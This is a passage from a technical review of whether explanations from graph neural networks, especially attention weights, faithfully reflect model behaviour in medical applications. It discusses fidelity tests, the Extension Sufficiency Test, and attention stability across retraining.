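| Short texts | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

On the digit images, the quality of the explanations depended heavily on the model. The researchers turned each image into a graph of small patches. SMGNN classified 87% of the images correctly but highlighted background patches that look much the same for every digit. GSAT was more accurate and mostly highlighted the digit itself. Yet GSAT did badly on the molecules, where Miao and colleagues had found that its highlights matched the known chemical groups nearly perfectly. The two teams used different underlying GNNs, and Azzolin and colleagues scored nodes rather than edges, so a good result for one version of GSAT may not apply to another.

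GSAT's result on the red and blue nodes shows a problem that would be easy to miss in medicine. One red node looks like a sensible reason for the answer "no", but the model had to compare all the red and blue nodes to reach that answer. Similarly, a model could present one abnormal blood test as its evidence when it had used the patient's entire record.

None of these datasets contained patients, and the pressure for short explanations probably made some of the failures more likely. But doctors have little time and would want short explanations too. Some researchers have suggested having the selector and classifier share one GNN to prevent such codes. GSAT already does this, but more than half of its explanations for the molecules still failed. Azzolin and colleagues also showed that developers can train a model to give plausible explanations that omit information it relies on.

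### Why common fidelity scores miss the problem

Suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue ones and a green one, and the model predicts "no" and presents the green node as its evidence. That explanation can get the highest possible score on both of the usual fidelity measures, Fid⁻ for sufficiency and Fid⁺ for necessity.

Fid⁻ gives the model only the explanation, which here is the green node. With zero red and zero blue nodes, the graph is a tie, which counts as "no", so the selector shows the green node again and the prediction stays the same. The explanation therefore appears sufficient.

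Fid⁺ removes the explanation and keeps everything else. Without the green node, the selector has no node to pass on for "no", and the classifier becomes completely uncertain, so the explanation appears necessary as well. In general, tests of necessity do little to detect this failure because the classifier does depend on the node it receives, even if that node is irrelevant to the task.

Some newer scores delete random edges outside the explanation. They also fail to detect the problem, because deleting edges doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes.

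Azzolin and colleagues measured how often such tests rejected explanations they knew were unfaithful. Fid⁻ rejected 12% of these explanations for SMGNN on the red and blue nodes, and a test that deletes edges outside the explanation rejected none. Fid⁺ rejected only 5% for GSAT on the molecules. Most tests of sufficiency did much better on the digit images, so a test that works on one kind of graph may fail on another.

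### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin and colleagues proposed the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) to catch more of these cases. It keeps the explanation $R$ in place, adds back different parts of the original graph $G$, and records the largest change in the prediction:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $G'$ is any graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original, and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. If the explanation contains everything the prediction depends on, no choice of $G'$ should change the prediction.

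The same idea works for an attention explanation. Take the earlier low-risk example, with messages of 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0, and suppose that someone explains the prediction by pointing to A, which has the highest attention weight. There are four graphs to check:

| Neighbours present | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | Low risk |
| A and B | 0.13 | Low risk |
| A and C | 0.56 | High risk |
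| A, B and C | 0.48 | Low risk |

Fid⁻ checks only the first row and accepts A as sufficient. EST rejects A because the prediction changes when C is present and B is not. An explanation that included both A and B would pass.

Larger graphs have too many possible extensions to check, so Azzolin and colleagues tried 50 random ones for each explanation. To make each extension, they kept the explanation and removed about half of the other nodes, then about half of the remaining edges outside the explanation. They rejected the explanation if any extension changed the prediction or made it highly uncertain.

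EST rejected at least 94% of the explanations known to be unfaithful for the molecules and nearly all of those for the digit images, but only about half of those for the red and blue nodes. The sampling helps explain the lower figure. With three red nodes and two blue ones, a random half of the graph has more blue nodes than red about 19% of the time, so 50 attempts will almost certainly expose the green node. With 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, this happens less than twice in a million attempts. In one experiment on these graphs, more attempts raised the rejection rate to about 65%.

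EST can also reject faithful explanations. A brain graph missing half its regions is unlike any graph in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to trust an unfaithful explanation. When tested on explanations that contained all the relevant information, EST wrongly rejected about 1% for the red and blue nodes and between 1% and 7% for the digit images. These rates are low, but a medical model could be more sensitive to missing data.

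The test doesn't penalise irrelevant content. An explanation that includes the whole graph always passes, since there is nothing left to add. GSAT had no rejections on the short texts because its explanations highlighted every word, which also made them useless. A low rejection rate means little unless the explanations are also reasonably short.

A faithful explanation may still highlight something unrelated to the disease, such as traces of one hospital's scanner. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that fidelity scores can't distinguish such coincidences from real causes. They propose training a new model to focus on what an explanation highlights, then testing it on data that differ from the training data. If the explanation highlights a real cause, the new model should perform better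 on those data. Their score is for post-hoc methods and measures whether an explanation helps predict the outcome on different data, not whether it describes the original model.

### Explanations that change on a second pass

A self-explainable model's explanation can also change when the model is run again on the part of the graph it selected. If that part contains the evidence, the second run should select the same edges. Tai and colleagues found that some edges drop out and others appear, even though the model hasn't changed. They call this self-inconsistency.

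Message passing is the direct reason an edge's score can change after the first selection. The selector computes the score from the vectors of the edge's two end nodes, and those vectors contain information from the surrounding graph. When the first selection weakens some of the surrounding edges, it changes the vectors and can therefore change the score.

On benchmarks with known answers, the edges that mattered for the task mostly kept their scores, while some of the irrelevant ones did not. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model learns stable high scores for some edges and stable low scores for others, and that the scores of the remaining edges depend mainly on their surroundings. Some irrelevant edges may therefore get high scores only because of what is near them.

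Penalizing large explanations too heavily also makes the scores of important edges unstable. When Tai and colleagues increased SMGNN's size penalty on an artificial dataset, its accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. At the highest penalty, the scores of important edges depended on their surroundings at least as much as those of irrelevant edges did.

They use the inconsistency to improve the explanation, with a method called Self-Denoising. It runs the model a second time and lowers the score of every edge whose score changed:

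$$\tilde{m}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \left(1 - \eta\,\left|m^{(1)}_{ij} - m^{(2)}_{ij}\right|\right) m^{(1)}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $m^{(1)}_{ij}$ and $m^{(2)}_{ij}$ are the edge's scores on the first and second pass, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\eta$ is 1, an edge that scores 0.9 and then 0.4 drops to 0.45, while an edge that scores 0.8 both times stays at 0.8, so their order reverses. The method needs no retraining and adds only about 4% to 6% more computation. It improved explanations from several types of self-explainable model.

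Stable scores can still be misleading. Suppose the model in the red and blue example shows the green node and then runs again on that node alone. It finds a tie, predicts "no" and shows the green node again. The explanation is consistent, and Self-Denoising would leave it unchanged.

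## Whether attention weights track what changes a prediction

If a model relies on an input, changing that input should change the output. Researchers can therefore check an attention map by comparing how inputs rank by attention with how they rank by the change in output when each one is altered. Jain and Wallace did this for words in hospital discharge summaries. Shin and colleagues did it for edges in non-medical graphs, where their corrected scores, GAtt, performed well. Several 2026 studies have run similar tests on models of genes and brain signals, with conflicting results.

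### How the test works

The researchers start with a trained model and leave its parameters alone. On a gene network, the test then has three steps:

1. **Score each gene by attention.** The researchers combine the weights on all the edges that touch the gene, usually by averaging them.
2. **Score each gene by its effect.** They calculate its permutation importance by shuffling its values among the test patients, or they use SHAP.
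3. **Compare the rankings.** Spearman's correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Another version of the test deletes edges directly and, like the test by Nerini and colleagues, compares deleting the highest-ranked ones with deleting random ones.

Permutation importance measures lost accuracy, while SHAP measures changes in the output, whether or not the output is correct. A gene that moves predictions towards the right answer for some patients and towards the wrong one for just as many would have a high SHAP value but little permutation importance.

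### Why removal and shuffling can mislead

Both versions of the test can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, as in the earlier example of shuffling one blood pressure reading but not the other. Suppose the values of two genes have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a standard deviation of 1. In real patients, the gap between the two values has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Shuffling one gene's values removes the correlation and raises the standard deviation of the gap to about 1.41.

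Shuffling features can leave edges between nodes that are no longer similar, as in patient graphs. SHAP can also create unnatural inputs when it fills in missing features with values from other patients. Deleting edges avoids impossible gene values but can leave a node with no neighbours, which may never have happened in training.

One alternative is to remove the data and train the model again, as many of the studies reviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues do. But this tests a new model that has adapted to the missing data, not the model being explained. If two genes carry the same information and the original model relied on the first, the new one can use the second without losing accuracy, which would make the first gene look unimportant.

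A wrong explanation can also pass a removal test, as Azzolin and colleagues showed for self-explainable models. The results below are therefore evidence about attention, but none directly shows what a model used.

### The ADHD study

Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, tested a GAT that used gene activity in blood to identify people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The data came from 76 people, 39 with ADHD and 37 without, including 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had the disorder.

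Ali trained the model five times, each time on about 60 people, and tested it on the remaining 15 or so. Twins stayed in the same group, so the model was never tested on the twin of someone it had trained on. Each person's graph had 300 nodes, one for each of the genes whose activity varied most in the training group. Two genes shared an edge if their activity correlated at 0.6 or above, or if a database listed an interaction between their proteins. The graphs had about 2,900 to 5,500 edges.

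Ali scored each gene by averaging the attention weights on all its edges across all participants. Each round of training selected its own 300 genes, so the final comparison covered 475 genes.

| Methods compared | Correlation across 475 genes | Genes shared between the top 20s |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and permutation importance | −0.35 | 0 |
| Attention and SHAP | −0.22 | 0 |
| Permutation importance and SHAP | 0.27 | 2 |

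Genes with high attention tended to have less effect on the model than genes with low attention. Among the top 100 genes, attention's correlations with permutation importance (−0.57) and SHAP (−0.41) were more negative. Ali concludes that attention can suggest hypotheses but is not evidence of a biological mechanism unless other methods confirm it.

The study also shows how a flawed analysis can make attention look reliable. In an earlier version, some twin pairs were split between the training and test data, and information from the test patients influenced the choice of genes. Several genes already suspected of a role in ADHD were prominent in that version's attention network, and removing them lowered accuracy, so attention agreed with both the literature and the removal test. After Ali corrected these and other errors, only one of those genes remained in the network, with a single connection,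 and removing it and retraining the model raised accuracy slightly.

### How strong the ADHD evidence is

The lack of shared genes among the top-20 lists is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of 475 genes would have no top-20 genes in common about 42% of the time. They would share two or more about 20% of the time, so the overlap between permutation importance and SHAP is not remarkable either.

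The figures for the top 100 genes may also be less striking than they look. If Ali pooled the top 100 from both methods, most of the pooled genes would be high on one list and lower on the other. This alone would create a correlation of about −0.58 between two unrelated rankings of 475 genes, almost the same as the reported −0.57.

The correlations across all 475 genes are better evidence, but the two comparison methods, permutation importance and SHAP, agreed only weakly with each other (a correlation of 0.27). Either at least one of them is a poor guide to what the model used, or they measure different things. Their weak agreement doesn't explain why attention's correlations were negative, though. If the two methods were equally noisy measures of the same quantity, a perfect measure of it should have a correlation of about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) with each. Noise in a measure would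 bring its correlations closer to zero but would not normally make them negative.

A more serious problem is that the model may not have learned anything about ADHD. Its AUROC was 0.644, where 0.5 is chance. Ali shuffled the diagnoses and retrained the model 150 times, so that there was nothing real to learn. The retrained models had an average AUROC of 0.613, and about a third of them did at least as well as the original (p = 0.327). They scored above 0.5 partly because Ali kept the version of each model that did best on its test patients, which favours lucky results.

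SHAP can measure how much each gene affects a model's outputs, even when the model has learned nothing useful and the outputs are wrong. Permutation importance is harder to interpret for such a model because it measures a drop in accuracy, and the original accuracy may have been mostly luck. With about eight people with ADHD and seven without in each test group, the AUROC depends on only 56 pairs of people, so reversing the order of one pair changes it by nearly 0.02.

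The ADHD study is therefore good evidence that attention can misrepresent a model's behaviour when the dataset is small and the signal is weak, as in many medical studies. The study does not show how attention behaves in a model that has clearly learned to recognise a disease.

Attention also added little to the model's performance. The GAT's average AUROC across 20 splits of the data was 0.624, compared with 0.599 for a similar GNN without attention. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument about the news tasks, the attention weights in such a model are unlikely to explain its predictions.

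### How the number of neighbours affects attention

Ali suggests that attention may have followed technical differences between blood samples or the number of connections each gene had, but tested neither explanation. The second is plausible because of how the softmax is calculated.

The attention weights entering a node add up to 1. If a gene has $d$ neighbours and also counts as its own neighbour, the average weight entering it is

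$$\bar{\alpha} = \frac{1}{d+1}$$

The average attention weight is 0.33 for a gene with two neighbours and 0.024 for a gene with 40. Training can change which neighbour gets the largest share, but not this average. Scores that average attention over a gene's edges therefore tend to be lower for genes with more neighbours.

These genes may also have more influence on the prediction, because they send their data to more nodes. For example, suppose gene H has 20 neighbours, each connected to one other gene besides H. The model has one layer, gives equal attention to every neighbour and averages all 21 nodes at the end.

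| Gene | Neighbours | Average attention on its edges | Share of the final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 20 | 0.19 | 32% |
| Each of the others | 2 | 0.26 | 3.4% |

H has the lowest attention score but by far the largest share of the final average. The model treats all genes the same, so the negative relationship between attention and influence comes entirely from how the genes are connected in the network.

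Ali's model had two layers and a less regular network, so this effect may have been weaker there. If genes form separate clusters in which every gene is linked to every other, those in larger clusters still have lower average attention but no extra influence, so the correlation would be close to zero. The number of neighbours is therefore only a possible explanation of Ali's result.

Researchers could multiply each attention weight by $d+1$, where $d$ is the number of neighbours of the gene that receives the message, so that an equal share always counts as 1. If the negative correlation then disappeared, the number of neighbours was probably responsible for it.

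Researchers could also compare the attention scores with those from a model with random parameters. Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, ran a similar test on four explanation methods, none of which used attention. They added random noise to the model's parameters and measured how much the explanations changed. On a scale of percentages, explanations from one version of a method changed by 0.03 on average, while those from a version of another changed by 15.89. An explanation that barely changes when noise is added can't depend much on what the model learned.

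Post-hoc methods also differ in how they treat well-connected genes, so the choice of comparison method matters. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) applied four of these methods to a GNN that classifies breast cancer samples and examined the network around four well-known cancer genes, all hubs with many connections. Integrated gradients gave the hubs and their direct neighbours at least four times as much attribution as an even spread would, while GNNExplainer gave them less than a third as much. The study did not test attention, but an attention ranking that favours hubs would look more faithful when compared with integrated gradients than with GNNExplainer.

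An explanation that favors hubs or heavily studied genes may accurately reflect a model that relies on them. Allemailem and colleagues point out that such an explanation can be faithful to the model without highlighting the mechanism of a disease.

### A result in attention's favour

The clearest support for attention as an explanation in a medical GNN comes from Kang, Elisabet and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer’s Stage Assessment Using Resting-State fNIRS*. They trained a GAT to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease, people with mild cognitive impairment and healthy people. The data came from a headset that uses near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The graph's nodes were 48 measurement channels, and two channels shared an edge if the complexity of their signals rose and fell together.

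The model had an average F1 score of 0.846 across the three groups, so there was much more predictive performance to explain than in Ali's model. When Kang and colleagues deleted the 10% of edges with the highest attention weights, the score fell by 0.231. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen edges lowered it by an average of only 0.026 over 1,000 repetitions. They conclude that attention correctly identified the connections that mattered most for the classification.

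This is direct evidence that the highly weighted edges were important as a group. It also tests the edge weights directly, without converting them into node scores. But the researchers compared attention only with random deletion. In Serrano and Smith's experiments on text, ranking by attention also often beat a random order, yet ranking by gradients did better.

The number of neighbours may also have affected this result. A channel with one neighbour gives it an average weight of about 0.5, while a channel with 20 gives each about 0.05. The top 10% of edges therefore tend to include many edges of poorly connected channels, and deleting them could cut those channels off from the rest of the graph. Random deletion would more often remove a few of the many edges around well-connected channels, which can still receive information from their other neighbours.

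Those edges would still matter to the model, so their high attention weights would not be wrong. But the researchers could have found them by counting neighbours, without looking at what the model had learned. A stricter test would compare attention with a ranking based only on the number of neighbours, or delete random edges from equally well-connected channels.

The same property of the softmax could help explain both results. In the ADHD study, averaging over edges may have lowered the scores of influential, well-connected genes. In the Alzheimer's study, this property may have given the highest ranks to the edges that were most disruptive to delete.

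### Attention in single-cell models

Attention also has a mixed record in models of individual cells. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in millions of cells. Both are transformers rather than GNNs, but each gene still receives a weighted sum of information from other genes. The models have no fixed network of edges, so differences in the number of neighbours can't affect the weights as they can in a GNN.

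Some biologists interpret the attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov tested this for Geneformer with data from experiments in which researchers silenced one gene at a time and measured how the others responded. If the interpretation is right, the attention weights between the silenced gene and the others should predict which of them respond. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions for two human cell lines, K562 (from leukaemia) and RPE1 (from the retina).

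| Basis for the prediction | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much the other gene's activity varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple measures of the other gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change after adding attention to those three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In the RPE1 cells, attention was clearly better than correlation, but a measure of how much a gene's activity varies, which requires no model, was better than both. When Kendiukhov combined this measure with the gene's average activity and how often it was undetected, attention added almost nothing. Attention seems to have identified genes that respond to many different interventions rather than specific links between pairs of genes. In a third set of experiments, where researchers activated genes instead of silencing them, attention did worse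 than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

These experiments compare attention with biology, so they do not show what changes the model's own output. Kendiukhov tested this more directly by switching off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads. Switching off the 50 heads whose weights best matched a database of known gene regulation lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a statistically significant change. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that best match known regulation are less important than random ones.

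That conclusion holds only for predicting the results of the experiments. The top-ranked heads strongly affected Geneformer's own output. Switching them off changed it 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random heads.

The position of the heads may explain part of the difference. The starting AUROC of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13, and the weights that best match known gene regulation are mostly in late layers. If Kendiukhov measured the AUROC in layer 13 throughout, switching off heads in later layers could not have affected it. This would also explain why switching off every head in layer 14 left the result exactly the same.

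### Studies that tested other explanations

Some recent studies of explanations in medical GNNs seem relevant to attention but did not test it. In *xGNN4MI*, Maurer, Hempel and colleagues (2026) say their model pays "selective attention" to parts of an electrocardiogram (ECG), but the model has no attention weights. They used an ordinary graph convolutional network and explained it with GNNExplainer. Each node was a short segment from one of the 12 ECG leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles.

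For heart attacks in the front wall, GNNExplainer gave the highest scores to leads V1 to V3, which doctors also use to locate the damage. For heart attacks in the lower wall, it emphasised leads II and III, as expected, but also aVR, which is not a standard lead for that diagnosis. The researchers suggest that aVR may reflect a risk of severe complications. This is possible, but it is easy to fit an unexpected result to medical knowledge after the fact.

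Maurer and colleagues compared these scores with textbook knowledge but did not report a test in which they removed the highlighted leads, so their evidence is about plausibility. They also calculated explanations only for patients whom the model had classified correctly. On data from a second group of people, the model recognised only 32% of the healthy people, down from 85%, but the average map of its correct predictions looked much the same and did not reveal this failure.

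Sadeghi and colleagues left attention out of their benchmark because they wanted to compare methods on an existing model, MOGONet, and attention can't be added to a finished model. They also checked whether each method's 30 highest-scoring features had a higher average score than random sets of 30. The top 30 will always have a higher average than a random set, so this check doesn't test faithfulness.

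*HiGATE*, which presents a system for analysing tissue images, comes closer because its model does use graph attention. The researchers tested the system's explanations by removing nodes. The explanation scores correlated with the resulting loss of accuracy at 0.82, compared with 0.51 for GNNExplainer. However, those scores came from integrated gradients, and the comparison did not include the attention weights. The model had already computed these weights, so the researchers could have tested them the same way with little extra work.

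## Whether attention weights stay the same when a model is retrained

Training a GAT twice on the same data usually produces two different models. Each run starts from random parameters and learns its own matrix $W$ and vector $a$, so the attention weights can differ even when the accuracy doesn't. This matters most when researchers present the weights as findings about a disease. If two equally accurate models make the same prediction for a patient but with different attention weights, a doctor can't treat either set of weights as a fact about the illness.

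Suppose a hospital retrains the readmission model and gets the second set of numbers below.

| Neighbour | First model: weight | First model: message | Second model: weight | Second model: message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.4 | 0.245 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.9 |

Both models give a score of 0.706 and predict high risk, but the first relies mainly on A and the second on C. Deleting A from the first model, or C from the second, lowers the score to about 0.32 and changes the prediction. Each set of weights therefore identifies the neighbour that most affects its own model's prediction, but neither shows which earlier patient is medically most relevant.

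To compare attention weights between text models, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ with average $m$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha'_j \ln\frac{\alpha'_j}{m_j}$$

The result is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap at all. For the two readmission models it is about 0.25, although their predictions are the same.

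### Why the random start can decide the weights

Training adjusts a neighbour's raw score $e_k$ according to how much the prediction would change. In a one-layer model with score $z$, that effect is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_k} = \alpha_k\,(m_k - z)$$

where $m_k$ is the neighbour's message. If all the neighbours send the same message, $m_k$ equals $z$ and the effect is zero. This patient's data then give the model no reason to prefer one neighbour, and the weights depend on the random start and on what the model learned from other patients.

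Training has other random elements, such as the order of the examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied these elements and the random start one at a time in groups of 100 models. They compared models that made the same prediction for the same input. On tabular data, the features ranked as most important generally differed most between models with different random starts. The study used post-hoc explanations of ordinary neural networks and did not test attention, but it shows that the random start alone can change what a model relies on.

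Changing the data split has a larger effect, because the model learns from different patients. Sometimes the graph changes as well, as in Ali's ADHD study, where each round of training selected its own genes. Attention heads can differ without any retraining, since they are parts of one trained model. FGAI's stability requirement covers none of these cases, because it concerns small changes to the weights of a single model.

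### A thousand versions of one clinical model

In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) report the largest retraining test of attention on patient data. They trained 1,000 versions of one attention-based model from different random starts. The model used detailed clinical time series to predict whether patients would die and to group them by severity of illness. Each attention weight applied to one measurement at one time, such as heart rate at a particular hour.

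The weights for individual patients differed significantly across the 1,000 versions. Yadav and Subbian inspected the distributions visually and found that the models didn't consistently focus on the same measurements and times. They concluded that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions based on this kind of data.

Researchers had seen the same problem in text models. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that attention differed between models trained with different random seeds, especially when they detected diabetes from hospital records. Diabetes detection was also the task on which Jain and Wallace could not change the weights much without changing a positive prediction. Attention may therefore strongly affect each model's predictions and still differ between models, although the two results may come from different groups of patients.

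Yadav and Subbian's model was a recurrent network, not a GNN, so their result doesn't transfer directly to graphs. In a recurrent network, a drop in blood pressure at hour 5 can affect the vectors for every later hour, so one trained version might put its weight on hour 5 and another on hour 20 while using the same information. A GAT on a sparse graph has fewer places to put the weight, with three choices for a patient with three neighbours compared with 2,400 for 50 measurements at each of 48 hours.

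The same underlying cause applies to GATs, which also start from random parameters and whose nodes can have neighbours that carry interchangeable information. But a graph can make attention look more stable than it is. A patient's only neighbour gets a weight of 1 in every version of the model, so a stability score that includes many such patients is a poor measure of what the models learned.

### Retraining tests on biomedical graphs

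Direct tests of attention in medical GNNs are rare and small. In *Interpretable high-order knowledge graph neural network for predicting synthetic lethality*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of genes in which losing both kills a cell but losing either one does not. A drug that blocks one gene in such a pair can kill tumour cells that have already lost the other. The team ran an existing attention-based GNN, KG4SL, with three random seeds and compared the edge weights for one gene pair. The weights were unstable across the runs, while those from the researchers' own model, DGIB4SL, largely overlapped in all three.

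That is the right kind of test, but it covers only one gene pair and three runs, and the researchers were comparing KG4SL with their own model, DGIB4SL. Like GSAT, DGIB4SL explains its predictions by learning to select part of the graph, rather than by using attention.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason two correct explanations might differ. The genes BRCA1 and PARP1 form a lethal pair, and there are at least two accounts of why. In one, single-strand DNA breaks become double-strand breaks. In another, the damage blocks the copying of DNA. If one training run highlighted the first mechanism and another the second, the explanations would disagree even though both were biologically sound.

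DGIB4SL therefore produces several explanations for each pair and rewards differences between them. If two explanations have vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length 1, the reward is proportional to

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & u_1^{\top}u_2\\ u_1^{\top}u_2 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1-(u_1^{\top}u_2)^2$$

This measure is 0 when the vectors are identical and 1 when they are at right angles. An attention map from a single run does not show such alternatives.

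Shaik and Sarmadi (2026), in *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, give more detailed figures for a GNN without attention. Their model predicts whether *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals, resists an important group of antibiotics. They trained it with five random seeds on data from 2,448 genomes and used GNNExplainer to list the 50 most important genes each time. They compared the lists with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items on the two lists together:

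$$J(S, T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

The average was 0.32, so two lists typically shared about 24 of their 50 genes. Random lists would have shared only one or two, since each genome's graph has about 1,700 genes. Nineteen genes appeared on all five lists. Outside this core, two lists typically shared only about five of their other 31 genes. A researcher who had trained the model only once could not have told which genes were in the core. GNNExplainer also learns a new mask each time, so some of the variation may come from the explainer rather than the model.

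Results also vary widely between datasets and types of GNN. *GRAFT (2026)*, which presents a method for finding the features a GNN relies on overall, reports a Jaccard similarity across seeds of 0.90 for a GNN without attention on one citation network, but only 0.11 for a GAT on another. These figures compare feature attributions rather than attention weights, and the datasets differed, so they can't show whether attention caused the gap.

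### When the heads of one model disagree

*Multimodal Brain Connectomics-Based Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Using Graph Attention Networks* (Safai, Vakharia and colleagues, 2022) describes a GAT trained on brain scans from 75 people with Parkinson's disease and 34 without it. The first layer had six attention heads. To find out which mattered, the researchers masked them one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy.

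| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy when masked | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Heads 5 and 6 tied for first place but highlighted different parts of the brain. Head 5 emphasised frontal and temporal regions and the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movement. Head 6 emphasised links between the cerebellum and the cortex. In their review of psychiatric studies, Chan and colleagues use this model to illustrate the unsolved problem of how to reconcile the heads of a single GAT.

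The masking results suggest that the two maps are complementary. The model's cross-validation accuracy was 86%, so losing 40 percentage points would reduce it to about chance. Masking either head caused a loss of this size, so the model's accuracy depended on both. A figure showing only head 5 would leave out something essential, and an average of the two maps would show a pattern that neither head used. However, the loss may overstate each head's importance, because the later layers had never received input with a head missing.

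The evidence that this model had learned to recognise Parkinson's disease is also modest. Safai and colleagues balanced the groups by generating 41 artificial healthy controls, then set aside 10% of the 150 cases for testing. The GAT's test accuracy of 73% corresponds to 11 correct predictions out of 15, compared with 12 for a random forest.

Retraining makes attention heads even harder to interpret because their numbering is arbitrary. Head 5 in one run may behave like head 2 in the next, so researchers have to match heads that behave alike before comparing runs head by head.

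### Different patients and different studies

Kang and colleagues, whose Alzheimer's model provided the clearest support for attention in a deletion test, also checked whether the same edges were important in each cross-validation fold. The overlap between folds, measured by Jaccard similarity, was fairly low, although a few edges were important in most folds. The researchers argue that complete stability would be unrealistic with a small sample and brain activity that varies from moment to moment.

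They also stress that the similarity never fell to zero, but this is a weak standard because two random selections of 10% of the edges would have a similarity of about 0.05. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets also share three-quarters of their patients, so models trained at separate hospitals would probably agree less.

Chan and colleagues' review shows that studies of GNNs and psychiatric disorders rarely check whether explanations stay the same when a model is retrained. Only six of the 65 studies used an objective measure of robustness, and these mostly assessed other properties, such as whether different explanation methods agreed. As a basic test, the review recommends training the same model from two random starts and comparing the explanations.

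The studies' findings varied greatly. Most of the 42 autism studies used the same public collection of brain scans, but no connection between two specific regions appeared in all 42, and the review found no reproducible links between larger brain networks. Several regions, including the thalamus and the precuneus, appeared in at least four studies. Some of that agreement could be chance. If 25 studies each named five of 116 regions at random, two or three regions would still appear in at least four studies.

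These studies used many explanation methods and brain atlases, so the disagreement isn't specific to attention. But a GAT's weights belong to connections, which are the hardest to match exactly. An atlas with 116 regions has 6,670 possible connections, and region boundaries may differ between atlases.

In a more encouraging result from the review, Kong and colleagues applied the same attention-based method to two depression datasets, and it highlighted several of the same connections in both. However, the method may have found connections that stand out in most brains rather than ones specific to depression. Four of the six shared connections that Chan and colleagues list join matching regions on the left and right sides of the brain, which tend to be strongly connected in healthy people too. A fifth, between two neighbouring parts of the left frontal lobe, also appeared when Kong and colleagues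 studied autism.

### Explaining a model and explaining a disease

Defenders of attention can reply that an explanation only has to be right about the model it explains. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can be one of several explanations supports this reply. In the readmission example, the two attention maps differ because the models differ, and reporting the same neighbour for both would be wrong. Inconsistency between models can't establish that any one of them has unfaithful weights, although Yadav and Subbian treat it as a challenge to faithfulness. Establishing that requires testing the model itself, for example by deleting the highlighted inputs.

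Even if attention weights change when a model is retrained, they may still be useful for checking a particular model. If a hospital's model relies on traces of one scanner, its doctors need to know, even if another training run would have produced a model without the fault. But the explanation applies only to the version in use. After an update, the same patient could receive the same prediction for a different reason, so the hospital would have to repeat its checks.

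The reply doesn't protect claims about biology. Apicella and colleagues use the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for equally accurate models that make the same prediction from different evidence. Such models belong to what researchers call a Rashomon set, which contains every model $f$ whose error $L(f)$ is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best model's:

$$\{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

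When several models are similarly accurate, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one model's explanation over another's. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier findings that noisy data increase the number of such models and that more training data makes explanations more consistent. Many medical datasets are both noisy and small.

Averaging importance scores over many training runs makes them less arbitrary. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) recommend this in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, after retraining P-NET 50 times on genetic data from 1,013 people with prostate cancer. P-NET is not a GNN, but its internal nodes stand for genes and biological pathways, and a post-hoc method scores their importance. The retrained models predicted about as well as the original. Many scores stayed similar, but others changed considerably. In a second model, DTox, the correlation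 between the scores from two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98.

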